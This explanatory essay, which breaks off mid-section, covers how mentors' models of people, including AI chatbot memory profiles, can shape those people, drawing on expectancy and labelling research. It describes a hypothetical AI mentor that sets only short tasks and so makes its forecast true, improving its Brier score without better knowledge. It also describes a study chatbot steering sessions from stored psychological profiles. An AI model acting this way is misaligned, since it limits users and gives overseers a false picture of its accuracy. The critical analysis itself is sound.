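# Performative user models: when a mentor's inferences shape the person they describe

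## What is a mentor's model of a person, and how could it change that person?

A mentor, such as a teacher, manager or chatbot, relies on a picture of what the person it advises is good at, what they avoid and how they feel. This picture is a *user model*, a set of claims about a person's traits, abilities, states or likely behaviour. It may be a written profile or an unspoken impression. A user model is *performative* if using it changes the person or the behaviour it describes. Sociologists have studied one form of this, the self-fulfilling prophecy, since the 1940s, and machine learning researchers now study it in statistical models whose forecasts affect the outcomes they predict.

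Suppose a mentor infers that a user does not finish long projects, because the user has started two and dropped both. The mentor therefore sets only short tasks, which the user completes. A year later the user has finished no long project, which looks to the mentor like confirmation of the inference.

The user had no long project to finish, so their record is zero finished out of zero attempts. Zero out of four would be informative, but quite different users could have produced this record. One would have dropped the next long project. A second would have finished it, and still could. A third could have finished it at the start of the year but now can't, having lost the habit or the confidence over twelve months of short tasks. The mentor was right about the first user and wrong about the second. It is now right about the third, but only because acting on its judgment made that judgment true.

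### Where an AI mentor's user model comes from

A human mentor forms an impression of a person and remembers it. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the service has to store information about the user and give it to the model later. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* reports that OpenAI launched memory in April 2024 as a way for users to ask ChatGPT to remember particular facts. A year later, OpenAI let the chatbot draw on all past chats, and it has since begun to generate a summary of each user that updates automatically. Syracuse University's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It* describes a similar system in Anthropic's Claude, which extracts details after each chat, such as the user's role and preferred formatting, and stores them as a running summary. Most of these details are mundane, like "prefers short answers",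 but a summary can also hold judgments about the user, like "does not finish long projects".

A service can also begin with an intake survey and have a language model turn the answers into prose. This tends to lose detail. For example, if a user ticks "sometimes" beside "I leave things unfinished", the model can turn that into a sentence about the user's character.

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) gives a detailed example of a stored profile. In the study, 22 adults chatted over several weeks with "Day", a companion chatbot that the researchers had built. Before each session, one language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the participant's entire chat history to generate a psychological profile, a list of observed patterns with a recommended approach to each, some memories to bring up, and goals for the session. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, received all of this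 along with every message and wrote Day's replies.

One profile of a woman who works on Korean literature mentioned her "current lack of self-discipline", which she had brought up herself. A few lines later, it described her as persistent once she builds momentum. Only the lack of self-discipline made it into the session goals, where Day was to explore her struggles with it and connect them to her anxieties about excelling in her field. Her answers would then become part of the history that Gemini used to write the next profile. For another participant, adjacent lines of the file paired an inference of "deep-seated guilt" about receiving kindness with the tactic of gently challenging their view of kindness as a transaction.

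The way such claims get into the file warrants caution. Day used one of two strategies, depth or breadth, and the depth prompt asked for five to seven "profound psychological insights" each time, whether it followed two short chats or nine long ones.

A chatbot can also make inferences about a user within a single chat without storing them. One participant felt understood when Day told her that she was so "fried" she could barely form words. Another participant gave short answers because she was uneasy about talking to an AI. Day's basic instructions treated a one-word reply as an example of a user who seems uninterested. Her short answers led Day to change the topic, which made her more uncomfortable. Users can also believe that a chatbot has made an inference when it hasn't. One participant thought Day had learned not to go deeper with them, until the researchers revealed that the breadth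 strategy never goes deep with anyone.

Yun and colleagues studied who seems to control a conversation, and did not test whether the profiles changed anybody. They found that 12 of the 22 participants acted on suggestions from the chatbot, Day (one went to a bookstore with his girlfriend), so it could affect what people did. Testing whether the profile contributed to that effect requires a trial of personalisation, such as one that Google DeepMind has run.

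### Three routes from the model to the person

The simplest way a mentor's model can change a person is through how the mentor treats them. The mentor acts on the model, and the person responds to that action, perhaps without knowing about the model. The user who gets only short tasks may never hear why. Day's participants were in roughly this position because they saw their profiles only in the closing interview, although Day sometimes voiced an inference in conversation.

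If the mentor instead tells the user "you are someone who doesn't finish long projects", the user may come to believe it and stop starting them, even if the mentor keeps offering them. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), the essay that named the phenomenon, describes a student who is convinced he will fail an examination, worries instead of studying, and fails without anyone else having to do anything. The user might equally resent the description and finish a long project to disprove it.

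Memory summaries make it ordinary for a mentor to tell people its model of them, since users can now open a page, read about themselves and object. But OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* warns that the summary may not include everything ChatGPT's memory can draw on, and that choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention a piece of information less often without deleting its source. A user who corrects the summary may therefore not have changed all the information that affects how ChatGPT treats them.

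Finally, third parties can act on the model. For example, the mentor might share its view with the user's manager, who then gives the long assignment to a colleague. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that affect what they predict, opens with a bank whose scoring model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which adds to the applicant's burden and can cause the default.

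When several third parties are involved, each one's action becomes evidence for the next. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) describes this process in a bank run, where one depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws money, a second sees the withdrawal and comes to believe the same, and so on until the bank fails. Similarly, one manager may withhold long projects from a user because of what the mentor said, and the next may do the same because the user's CV lists none. AI assistants add another channel. According to Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?*, Claude can also use what it remembers from chats when a user gives it a task in Cowork, such as drafting an update for the user's manager. A remark from a private conversation could in principle affect a document that the manager reads.

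Distinguishing the routes matters because blocking one leaves the others open. Hiding the description from the user doesn't change how the mentor treats them. The routes can also conflict, as when a user hears the description, resolves to finish something long, and finds that the mentor offers only short tasks.

### Does the belief have to be false?

Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" which evokes new behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". His main illustration is a bank in 1932 that is solvent until a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money. The rumour causes the bank to fail, whereas astronomers' predictions of the return of Halley's comet have no effect on the comet. Merton used the phrase "reign of error" for what follows, when whoever spread the rumour can cite the collapse as proof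 that they were right.

The requirement of falsehood works well for the bank, whose books were in order the day before. It is harder to apply to a person. Two dropped projects don't settle whether it was false, at the start of the year, that the user does not finish long projects. Biggs points to the same difficulty when police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, because it is not clear that the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand. He resolves this by asking what would have happened otherwise. If the crowd would have dispersed had the police shown restraint, then the police's belief was "false or arbitrary", where "arbitrary" means that a different belief would have created a different reality. The same test for the mentor is whether the user would have finished a long project if the mentor had set one and expected the user to finish it.

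Merton gave a historical example similar to this comparison. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that Black workers were strikebreakers. Shut out of other work, many Black workers took jobs from employers whose regular workers were on strike, which seemed to confirm the claim. Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions later admitted Black workers.

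A true belief can also be performative. Suppose a mentor correctly believes that a user would drop a long project if given one now, but some months of practice on medium-length projects would have changed that. By setting only short tasks, the mentor keeps true a belief that the practice would have made false. Merton's definition doesn't cover this case because the belief was true from the start, yet the user's year went as it did because of what the mentor believed. The same applies when a mentor raises a real 60% chance of failure to 95%.

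Biggs keeps two other conditions. The first is that someone involved must misunderstand what happened and think the belief merely reflected the facts. "Performative" is broader and does not require this mistake, since a mentor may know that short tasks are keeping the user from long ones. The second condition, that the person or their behaviour must really change, still applies. If Day keeps asking a woman about her self-discipline, the transcripts will fill up with talk about it. That would make the profile look better supported, but it would not make her any less disciplined, so Biggs would count it as confirmation bias.

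A model's prediction can also change behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true, which Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. Fybish and Susnjak show the contrast between self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions with two hospital models. When one predicts a high risk of death, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. When the other predicts that a discharged patient is likely to return soon, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. Both predictions might have been sound when they were made, but the outcomes differ because of how each hospital responds.

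The mentor has the same choice. If it learns that the user tends to drop long projects, it could split one into weekly pieces and check in every Friday. If the user then finishes, the forecast for the year was wrong, though the user quite possibly would have dropped the project without the help.

### What it means for the model to be accurate

Checking a user model requires a *criterion*, a later measurement to compare it with, such as a test score, a behaviour or a self-report. The obvious criterion for the mentor's claim is the number of long projects the user finishes in the year. The zero-out-of-zero problem is a reason to prefer another, such as whether the user finishes a long project when somebody assigns it.

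If the model gives probabilities, two common measures of its accuracy are calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. If the mentor gives each of ten users a 70% chance of dropping a project, about seven should drop it. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate users who drop their projects from those who finish. Suppose the mentor gave 90% and 60% to two users who dropped their projects, and 70% and 20% to two who finished. The dropper had the higher forecast in three of the four possible dropper-finisher pairs, so discrimination is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average.

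The *Brier score* is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The squared gaps for the same four users are 0.01, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.175. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

None of these measures depends on how the outcome came about. Suppose the mentor forecasts an 80% chance that the user will finish no long project this year, when the real chance, if long projects are on offer, is 50%. The mentor's expected Brier score is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. Now suppose the mentor acts on its forecast and sets only short tasks. The user is then certain to finish no long project, and the score drops to 0.04. The mentor's record is now excellent because its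 choice of tasks helped cause the outcome, though it knows no more about the user than before.

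## How much do a teacher's or manager's expectations change the people they are about?

A mentor can change a person's performance by treating them in line with an expectation. Psychologists call this change an *expectancy effect*. It is hard to observe in an ordinary classroom because a teacher who expects poor work from a pupil has usually seen poor work already. If the pupil then does badly, the teacher may have caused it or only predicted it. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) argued that, to tell these apart, an experimenter has to give the teacher an expectation that isn't based on the pupil's past behaviour.

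Robert Rosenthal, a psychologist at Harvard, had already done this with rats. He gave 12 psychology students five rats each, all of the same strain. He told six students that their rats were bred to run mazes well, and the other six that theirs would run them poorly. The "bright" rats ran better from the beginning, while some of the "dull" ones would not leave the starting position. The students with "bright" rats later reported handling them more, and more gently. Rats can't understand a label, so unless the students misjudged the runs, the difference came from how the students treated the rats.

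### The Oak School experiment

Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, a school principal, then tried something similar with children at an elementary school in South San Francisco that they called Oak School. In May 1964 its teachers gave their pupils a standard intelligence test, Flanagan's Tests of General Ability (TOGA), believing it was a new Harvard test for predicting intellectual growth. It had a special cover that read "Test of Inflected Acquisition". The youngest children had to mark, for example, which of five drawn objects they could eat, or which of five shapes was the odd one out.

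That September the researchers picked about 20% of the children from a table of random numbers. At the end of the first staff meeting, they casually gave each teacher the names of the chosen children in the new class and said these pupils could be expected to make unusual gains that year. The researchers did nothing else to these children, who became known as "bloomers". They raised only favourable expectations because they did not want teachers to think that any child would do badly.

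The teachers gave the test again in January 1965, May 1965 and May 1966. Rosenthal and Jacobson's *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) takes its title from the sculptor in Greek myth whose statue came to life, and its main results are the IQ gains over the first year (differences are from unrounded gains):

| Grade | Bloomers | Their mean gain | Other pupils | Their mean gain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
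| 1 | 7 | 27.4 | 48 | 12.0 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 16.5 | 47 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 5.0 | 40 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.6 | 49 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 17.4 | 26 | 17.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11 | 10.0 | 45 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
| All | 65 | 12.2 | 255 | 8.4 | 3.8 |

An overall difference this large would arise by chance about 2 times in 100. Nearly all of it came from 19 children in the first two grades, where 47% of the bloomers gained at least 20 points, against 19% of the other pupils. In the four upper grades, the bloomers' advantage averaged about 0.7 points. Their overall advantage was 7.1 points in reasoning and 2.1 in verbal ability, and the verbal difference could easily have been due to chance.

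In the second year, the greatest gains shifted from the youngest children to those who had been in fifth grade when the researchers named them. Rosenthal and Jacobson suggested that the younger children, who by then had different teachers, may have needed continued contact with the teachers who had influenced them.

The teachers also described the bloomers as happier, more curious and more likely to succeed in later life. Many of the other pupils had gained in IQ too, but the more they gained, the less favourably their teachers rated them. Teachers gave the least favourable ratings to the pupils in the low-ability classes who had improved the most. If that pattern is real, a person can improve without their mentor thinking better of them.

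### Could the test measure what it was supposed to?

Robert Thorndike (1968), an educational psychologist, objected that the test could not measure the youngest children's reasoning at all. The first graders had an average reasoning IQ of 58 on the pretest, taken at the end of kindergarten. IQ here is mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so Thorndike calculated that a six-year-old with this score would have a mental age of about 3.5. The test's published tables did not go that low. He extended them downward and estimated that the average child got about 2 items right, whereas random guessing would give 5 or 6.

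Richard Snow, who had access to the original data, found even stranger individual records, which he reported in *Unfinished Pygmalion* (1969). One child had a reasoning IQ of 17 on the pretest and then 148, 110 and 112 on the later tests. Another had successive verbal IQs of 183, 166, 221 and 168, although the test had no norms above 160.

Rosenthal replied that a faulty pretest would not invalidate a later increase measured with the same test. He was partly right. The researchers picked the bloomers at random, so a bad test should be equally bad for both groups and can't by itself explain why one group gained more. But random selection is a weaker safeguard with so few children. Snow's first child had gained 93 points by the main retest in May 1965. One such child among the 19 youngest bloomers would raise their average gain by almost 5 points, compared with a total advantage in reasoning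 of 12.7 points. The controls in the same two grades gained 27 points in reasoning, about twice the supposed effect of expectation, and children do not normally become that much cleverer in a year.

The groups also started with different scores. Wineburg (1987) lists the pretest scores by class, and the bloomers had the higher reasoning average in five of the six youngest classes. In the lowest first-grade class, two bloomers averaged 53.5 and the 19 other children 30.8. This made the comparison uneven, but it doesn't explain the result away, because a higher starting score doesn't obviously favour a larger gain.

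Rosenthal's first attempt to repeat the experiment, with Judy Evans at two schools in a small Midwestern town, found no advantage in total IQ. In reasoning, the girls had benefited at Oak School, but in the Midwest the boys did. Boys named as bloomers gained over 16 points against less than 9 for other boys, while girls named as bloomers gained about 5 against 15 for other girls. Claiborn (1969), in *Expectancy Effects in the Classroom*, tried the manipulation in first-grade classrooms and found no relative gain after two months. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) cites Jussim and Harber's count of the replications in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2005), which found that only slightly over a third showed a significant effect.

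### Why it matters how well the teacher knows the pupil

Replications could give mixed results because there is no effect and a few studies found one by chance, or because some experiments didn't change what the teachers expected. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, tested the second explanation by combining 18 experiments. He expressed each result as *d*, the difference between the groups in IQ points divided by the control group's standard deviation (the usual spread of scores). The average was 0.11, or between one and two points on a typical IQ scale.

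He then sorted the experiments by how long the teachers had known their pupils before the researchers gave the teachers false information. In the four experiments where teachers and pupils had not yet met, the average effect was 0.32, or about five IQ points. It was 0.26 after one week of contact and 0.08 after two weeks. In the eight experiments with longer contact, the effect disappeared (−0.04). Prior contact accounted for more than half of the variation between studies. Claiborn's teachers had known their pupils for about 24 weeks.

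One of the long-contact experiments shows what may have gone wrong. Jose and Cody asked the teachers afterwards whether they had believed the information, and 61% had not expected the named children to improve. Some explained that they already knew what these children could do. Most of the teachers never held the expectation, so it could not affect their pupils.

The age pattern fits this explanation too. In the experiments with little prior contact, the effect was 0.31 in grades 1 and 2, 0.04 in grades 3 to 6, and 0.25 in grade 7. If young children were simply easier to influence, the effect should not return in grade 7. Raudenbush suggested that by third grade a child has a reputation in the school, which the next teacher knows before meeting the child. Seventh graders had just moved to junior high school, where teachers had little or no contact with the students' former teachers.

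Raudenbush also checked some of the complaints about testing. Among the low-contact experiments, the effect was about the same whether children were tested individually (0.24) or in groups (0.22). There was still an effect when the testers did not know which children were supposed to bloom, though it was smaller (0.21, compared with 0.34 when they knew). The one experiment that deliberately varied the testers' knowledge gives more reason for doubt. Pellegrini and Hicks found an effect of 0.85 when testers knew and 0.19 when they did not, which suggests that coaching during the test can produce much of an apparent gain.

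One limit of the timing result is that researchers who reached teachers early also tended to try harder to convince them. In one study the principal met each teacher to stress the importance of the false IQ scores, and in another the researcher also falsified past grades. Wineburg also questioned whether Raudenbush's results were as clear as Rosenthal thought, because an earlier meta-analysis by Smith had concluded that expectations have little effect on pupils' ability.

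A mentor who knows someone well may still affect them. The experiments show that teachers who know a pupil well are less swayed by a stranger's false description of that pupil. They do not show what happens when the teacher's own impression is wrong, and Raudenbush named naturally formed expectations as an open question. A mentor who has watched a user drop two projects will believe its own conclusion about them far more readily than the teachers in Jose and Cody's study believed a test.

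First impressions deserve particular suspicion for the same reason. A mentor receives the intake survey profile at week zero, before having any other evidence to compare it with. A language model that starts each conversation by reading a summary is in some ways like a new teacher with a list of names, unless it can also check the summary against the earlier conversations.

### What the teacher does differently

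Rosenthal and Jacobson doubted that teachers had spent more time with the bloomers. The teachers' answers did not suggest it, and in classes where the bloomers gained more, the other children did too. Extra conversation should also have helped verbal ability most, but the larger gains were in reasoning. Rosenthal and Jacobson guessed that the teachers had conveyed their expectations through tone of voice, facial expression, touch and posture. This was speculation, and Snow objected that the teachers could not remember the names on their lists and said they had hardly glanced at them.

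A teacher who expects a lot of one pupil may treat that pupil differently. Rosenthal later grouped the likely behaviours under four headings: climate, input, opportunity to respond and feedback.

*Climate* is the warmth of the teacher's manner. The teacher smiles more and is more patient, and the pupil becomes more willing to attempt something difficult. This can raise a test score without any change in ability because, as Thorndike noted, very young children's scores depend heavily on whether they are willing to try the items.

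*Input* is the amount and difficulty of what the teacher teaches. A pupil can learn harder material only if the teacher provides it. The mentor that sets only short tasks is restricting input, and however friendly it is, the user gets no practice at finishing long ones.

*Opportunity to respond* covers how often the teacher calls on a pupil and how long the teacher waits for an answer. If a teacher gives a promising pupil ten seconds and moves on from a weaker one after two, the promising pupil has more chances to work out the answer aloud. The teacher also hears more good answers from that pupil, which seem to confirm the original expectation.

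*Feedback* is what the teacher says about the pupil's answer. A teacher who expects a pupil to understand may explain exactly where the reasoning failed. A teacher who has given up on a pupil may offer vague praise or just supply the correct answer, neither of which helps much with the next problem.

Harris and Rosenthal (1985), in *Mediation of Interpersonal Expectancy Effects*, combined studies of behaviours like these and found better support for climate and input than for feedback. Evidence on this middle step is often thinner than evidence on outcomes because somebody has to observe the lessons. Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020), in *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, followed 1,026 first graders in 64 German classrooms but examined the role of feedback in only 19 of those classrooms.

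A teacher's expectations seem to affect the teacher's behaviour more easily than the pupil's IQ. Raudenbush summarises an early review by Baker and Crist that found significant effects on teacher-pupil interaction in 11 of 14 studies, on school achievement in 6 of 12, and on IQ in none of 9. In Smith's meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.38 for achievement and 0.16 for IQ. Snow (1995) described this as a continuum in which the effect weakens as the outcome gets further from the expectation. Thorndike (1969) had expected any effect to be clearest in skills that depend directly on teaching, such as reading and arithmetic. An unchanged ability score is therefore poor evidence that a mentor's expectations did no harm, because they could still have affected which skills the user practised and what the user finished.

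### A false belief that draws out its own evidence

Classroom studies measure pupils' scores long after teachers have formed their expectations, but a telephone experiment looked for an effect within a single conversation. Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid (1977), in *Social Perception and Interpersonal Behavior*, paired male and female students who had never met and had them talk by phone for ten minutes. Before the call, each man received a photograph, supposedly of his partner. It actually showed a different woman, whom other people had rated as either attractive or unattractive, and the researchers assigned the photographs at random. The women knew nothing about the photographs.

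Before the call, men who had seen a picture of an attractive woman expected their partner to be more sociable, poised and humorous. The researchers recorded the two voices on separate tracks and played only the woman's track to judges who did not know what her partner believed. These judges rated the women whose partners thought them attractive as warmer and more sociable. Other judges, who heard only the men, rated those who believed they were talking to an attractive woman as livelier and friendlier, so the women had apparently responded to the way the men spoke to them.

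Psychologists call this *behavioural confirmation*. The separate tracks make the result convincing, because the judges' own expectations could not have biased their judgements. The experiment therefore meets Biggs's condition that the person or their behaviour must really change, at least for ten minutes. It doesn't show that any woman became a warmer person, and she might have behaved differently with another partner the next day.

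A mentor can produce a similar result just through its choice of questions. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, asked participants to find out whether a stranger was an extravert. The participants tended to pick questions that suit extraverts, such as how the person would liven up a party. Anyone who answers such a question politely will sound somewhat extraverted, and listeners judged the strangers accordingly. When Day was instructed to explore a woman's struggles with self-discipline, its questions had the same bias.

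### Soldiers, employees and low expectations

The largest reported effects come from adults in training. In *Pygmalion Goes to Boot Camp*, Eden and Shani (1982) told instructors on an Israeli army command course that certain trainees, who were actually chosen at random, had high command potential. Those trainees did better than the others on objective tests. They also rated their instructors as better leaders, which suggests that the instructors had treated them differently.

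McNatt (2000), in *Ancient Pygmalion Joins Contemporary Management*, combined studies of managers and military instructors and found an average effect of 1.13 standard deviations. That is roughly ten times Raudenbush's average for IQ, but the outcomes are not comparable. Soldiers on a short course are learning specific skills from an instructor who controls most of their day, and McNatt found larger effects in the military than elsewhere. Sutton and Woodman (1989), in *Pygmalion Goes to Work*, tried to raise supervisors' expectations in a retail business and found no effect. The effect of an ordinary manager's expectations may be closer to the retail result than to the military one, because the manager already knows the staff and has less control over them.

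Raising expectations of some people may also lower them for the rest. If an instructor hears that four trainees in a group are exceptional, the others may look worse by comparison, and part of the gap would then come from the others doing worse. Eden later avoided this problem by giving leaders favourable information about their entire military units. Those units still outperformed units whose leaders had received no such message, so the contrast between trainees can't be the whole explanation.

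Low expectations are harder to study because few researchers are willing to give teachers falsely low reports of children's ability. In a 1956 study described by Rosenthal and Jacobson, Clifford Pitt reported fifth-grade boys' IQs to their teachers, adding ten points for one group, deducting ten for another and leaving a third unchanged. He found no effect on school achievement at the end of the year. However, the teachers had known the boys for nearly two months, which on Raudenbush's evidence is long enough for them to ignore the false scores.

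Other researchers have studied low expectations that teachers already held. In *Pygmalion, Galatea, and the Golem*, Babad, Inbar and Rosenthal (1982) asked teachers to name pupils for whom they had high or low expectations. Teachers who were easily swayed by biasing information treated the low-expectation pupils more dogmatically, and those pupils performed worse. Teachers who were less easily swayed showed no such difference in behaviour. The paper named the Golem effect after a clay creature in Jewish legend that became destructive. Since the teachers chose the pupils themselves, some of the gap in performance may have existed beforehand.

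In *Restraining the Golem*, Oz and Eden (1994) studied the effect of low expectations without lowering anyone's prospects. They told some military squad leaders that a low score on a fitness test did not mean a soldier was inept, and left other leaders to draw their own conclusions. Low scorers improved more under the leaders who were told this. The difference is an estimate of how much the usual interpretation harms low scorers. Similarly, a service could estimate how much the line "does not finish long projects" harms its users by removing it from some of their profiles and comparing the results.

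### How much of the forecast is simply correct?

None of these experiments shows how often ordinary expectations fulfil themselves, because people don't ordinarily form expectations at random. Jussim and Harber argued from 35 years of research that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but that their effects are typically small. They also argued that teachers' expectations may predict results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling.

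The usual way to separate the two is to see whether a teacher's expectation still predicts a pupil's later score once the pupil's earlier record is taken into account. Write $E$ for what the teacher expects in autumn, $P$ for the pupil's previous attainment and $Y$ for the score in June, each measured in standard deviations from its mean. A simple version of the model is

$$Y = bE + cP + \text{error}$$

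The correlation between expectation and result then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{corr}(E,Y) = b + c \cdot \operatorname{corr}(E,P)$$

The second part is accuracy, since the teacher expects more of pupils who already do well, and they usually continue to do well. The remainder, $b$, is an estimate of self-fulfilment. Suppose $b$ is 0.15, $c$ is 0.6 and the correlation between expectation and previous attainment is 0.75. The teacher's expectations then correlate 0.60 with the June results. Accuracy accounts for 0.45 of this and self-fulfilment for 0.15, or a quarter.

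The value of $b$ in this example is realistic. Jussim's summary of studies of naturally formed expectations, *Chapter 13. Teacher Expectations*, gives effects between 0 and 0.4, mostly from 0.10 to 0.20. Their simple average is 0.17, or 0.07 when larger studies are given more weight. Larger studies found smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.71 between sample size and effect size. Jussim attributes this to journals rarely publishing small studies unless the effect is big enough to be statistically significant.

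Even $b$ may overestimate self-fulfilment. A teacher may know that a pupil has started working harder, which last year's marks don't show. The expectation would then predict the June score because the teacher had noticed the extra effort, but this would be counted as influence. One check is to test whether the expectations of a teacher the pupil has not had yet predict the pupil's current score, which that teacher can't have affected. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, they did not, which makes such knowledge a less likely explanation for that paper's results.

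The estimate may also be too low. If earlier teachers' expectations helped to produce the record $P$, the formula counts their influence as the present teacher's accuracy. A comparison between classmates also won't show the harm done to all of them if a teacher expects little of the entire class.

The split also misses cases where a mentor's belief starts out true and the mentor's actions keep it true. Education Northwest, an American education research organisation, distinguishes self-fulfilling prophecies from *sustaining expectation effects*, in which a teacher keeps responding to an old expectation after the pupil has changed. For example, a girl might catch up in reading over the summer but still get the easy book in September. If she is near the bottom again by June, the teacher's forecast matches both her old record and her new score. The calculation would count this match largely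 as accuracy, though a harder book might have led to a different result.

### Who is most affected, and for how long

Expectations can have a small effect on average and still have a large effect on some people. Jussim reports unusually large self-fulfilling prophecies among pupils who face stigma because of race, class or low achievement, though far fewer studies have tested this than the average effect. The evidence is mixed on whether these effects mostly help or harm. Some of the largest effects in Jussim's own research were helpful, but several other studies found more evidence of harm.

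Oak School provides only weak evidence for this argument, though it is sometimes cited. Children from Mexican families gained more from favourable expectations than other children did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the boys, those whom strangers had rated as looking more Mexican benefited most, with a correlation of 0.70 for total IQ, but that correlation is based on only seven boys.

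Small effects could still matter if they added up over a school career. Suppose every year's teacher has the same low expectation and costs a pupil 0.15 standard deviations. If nothing faded, six years would cost 0.9, which is enormous. If half of the accumulated loss disappeared each year before the next teacher added to it, the total would never exceed 0.30, because

$$0.15 + 0.15(0.5) + 0.15(0.5)^2 + \dots = \frac{0.15}{1-0.5} = 0.30$$

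How quickly the effects of teachers' expectations fade matters as much as their size each year. Jussim and Harber concluded that the effects are more likely to fade than accumulate, and Jussim later wrote that they do not accumulate over time in classrooms. He accepts that several teachers can affect a pupil at once, but argues that the usual estimates of 0.1 to 0.2 already include their combined effect.

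It is good news that the effects of a teacher's expectations fade for a pupil who gets a new teacher, and perhaps a new opinion, every year. The same may not hold for a user who keeps one mentor for years, especially if the mentor carries forward a written profile and uses it to set every task.

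## What happens when people are told what they are like?

In most expectancy experiments, the teachers and instructors kept their expectations to themselves. A mentor can also tell the person what it has inferred about them, in conversation or through a memory summary. If the description changes how the person acts or sees themselves, the change is a *labelling effect*.

People usually call someone generous because they have seen that person give, and someone who gave last week may well give again without being called generous. To test whether the description itself changes behavior, experimenters therefore have to assign descriptions without regard to what each person is like, as they did with teachers' expectations.

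### Telling children that they are tidy

In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (1975), Miller, Brickman and Bolen compared three classes of fifth graders. One class repeatedly heard that they were neat and tidy people, another heard that they should be, and the third heard nothing about tidiness. According to a blog post by Cass (2014), this went on for eight days. The second class had lessons on ecology and littering, while the first class's teacher praised the children for not dropping sweet wrappers.

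The researchers measured tidiness by giving each class a written assignment to throw away and counting how many children used the bin. Beforehand, only 15% did so in the class that would be told it was tidy, 16% in the class that would get lessons, and 20% in the class that would get neither. The description was untrue of most of the children who heard it. Afterwards, the class that had heard it improved the most. Two weeks later it was still doing better, while the class that had received lessons had fallen slightly below the class that got neither. This fits Merton's strict definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which requires the belief to be false at the start.

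But each condition had only one class, so a persuasive teacher or a few influential children could have produced the same result. Each child also heard the teacher describe the rest of the class as tidy, and may have used the bin because the others seemed to be using it.

In a second experiment, second graders repeatedly heard either that they were good at maths or that they were motivated to do well in it. Both worked better than persuasion or no treatment, but children who were rewarded for solving problems also did well. The researchers suggested that persuasion often fails because it contains a negative label. A teacher who says "you should be tidy" implies that the child isn't. By the same reasoning, a mentor that keeps urging a user to finish something for once is also telling them that they don't finish things.

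### One donation and the word "generous"

In *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, Kraut (1973) labeled individual people. A woman collecting for the Heart Association visited homes in New Haven, Connecticut. She told a random half of those who gave, "You are a generous person," and handed them a card about charitable people. She told a random half of those who refused that they were uncharitable and didn't normally give to such causes. The rest got a health leaflet and no description.

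One to two weeks later, a man came to the same homes to collect donations for multiple sclerosis. He did not know what anyone had heard on the first visit.

| First visit | Description | People | Average gift on second visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave | Generous | 37 | $0.70 |
| Gave | None | 62 | $0.41 |
| Refused | Uncharitable | 27 | $0.23 |
| Refused | None | 27 | $0.33 |

Of the donors who were told they were generous, 62% gave again, compared with 47% of the other donors. The "uncharitable" label seemed to reduce giving, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Kraut thought people might have rejected an insulting label more readily than a flattering one, or that refusers already gave so little that their gifts could hardly fall.

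The second collector failed to reach 38% of the people labelled generous, compared with 17% or 18% of every other group, which is a weakness of the experiment. If all the donors the collector missed would have given nothing, the averages fall to about $0.43 with the label and $0.34 without it, and the gap shrinks from 29 cents to 9. The label also made no difference to whether people gave old clothes and other goods to Goodwill, although some people told the researchers they thought of Goodwill as a removal service rather than a charity.

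Kraut also calculated the correlation between each person's first and second gifts. Among people who had heard no description of themselves, it was 0.06, so one donation was almost useless for predicting the next. Among those who had heard one, it was 0.64. Kraut warned that these figures exaggerate the difference because the gifts were unevenly distributed. The result is still a problem for any mentor that treats consistent behaviour as evidence of a trait. The first collector had seen only one donation, which was poor grounds for calling anyone generous. Saying so seems to have made the person's behaviour more consistent, which made the judgment look better founded than it was.

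### A genetic result assigned at random

A label from a genetic test can have more authority than a stranger's remark. People who take such a test may learn that they have a gene variant that makes them likely to gain weight. If they later gain weight, the variant may be responsible, or the news may have discouraged them.

Write $G=1$ for a person who has the risky variant and $T=1$ for a person who hears that they have it. In a simple model, a later outcome $Y$, such as how long the person can run, is

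$$Y = \alpha + \gamma G + \tau T + \text{error}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the effect of the gene and $\tau$ is the effect of being told. A clinic reports the true result, so $T$ always equals $G$. The average difference between its high-risk and low-risk patients is $\gamma + \tau$, and no amount of clinic data can separate the two effects. If a researcher instead chooses $T$ at random, the people who hear "high risk" and the people who hear "protected" have the same mix of genes, so the average difference between them is $\tau$.

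*Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (Turnwald, Goyer and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments. The researchers tested each participant's DNA, then had them do a task in the laboratory before hearing any result. On a later visit, the researchers randomly told each participant that they had either the high-risk or the protected version of a gene, and had them repeat the task. Some participants therefore heard the truth and others heard the opposite.

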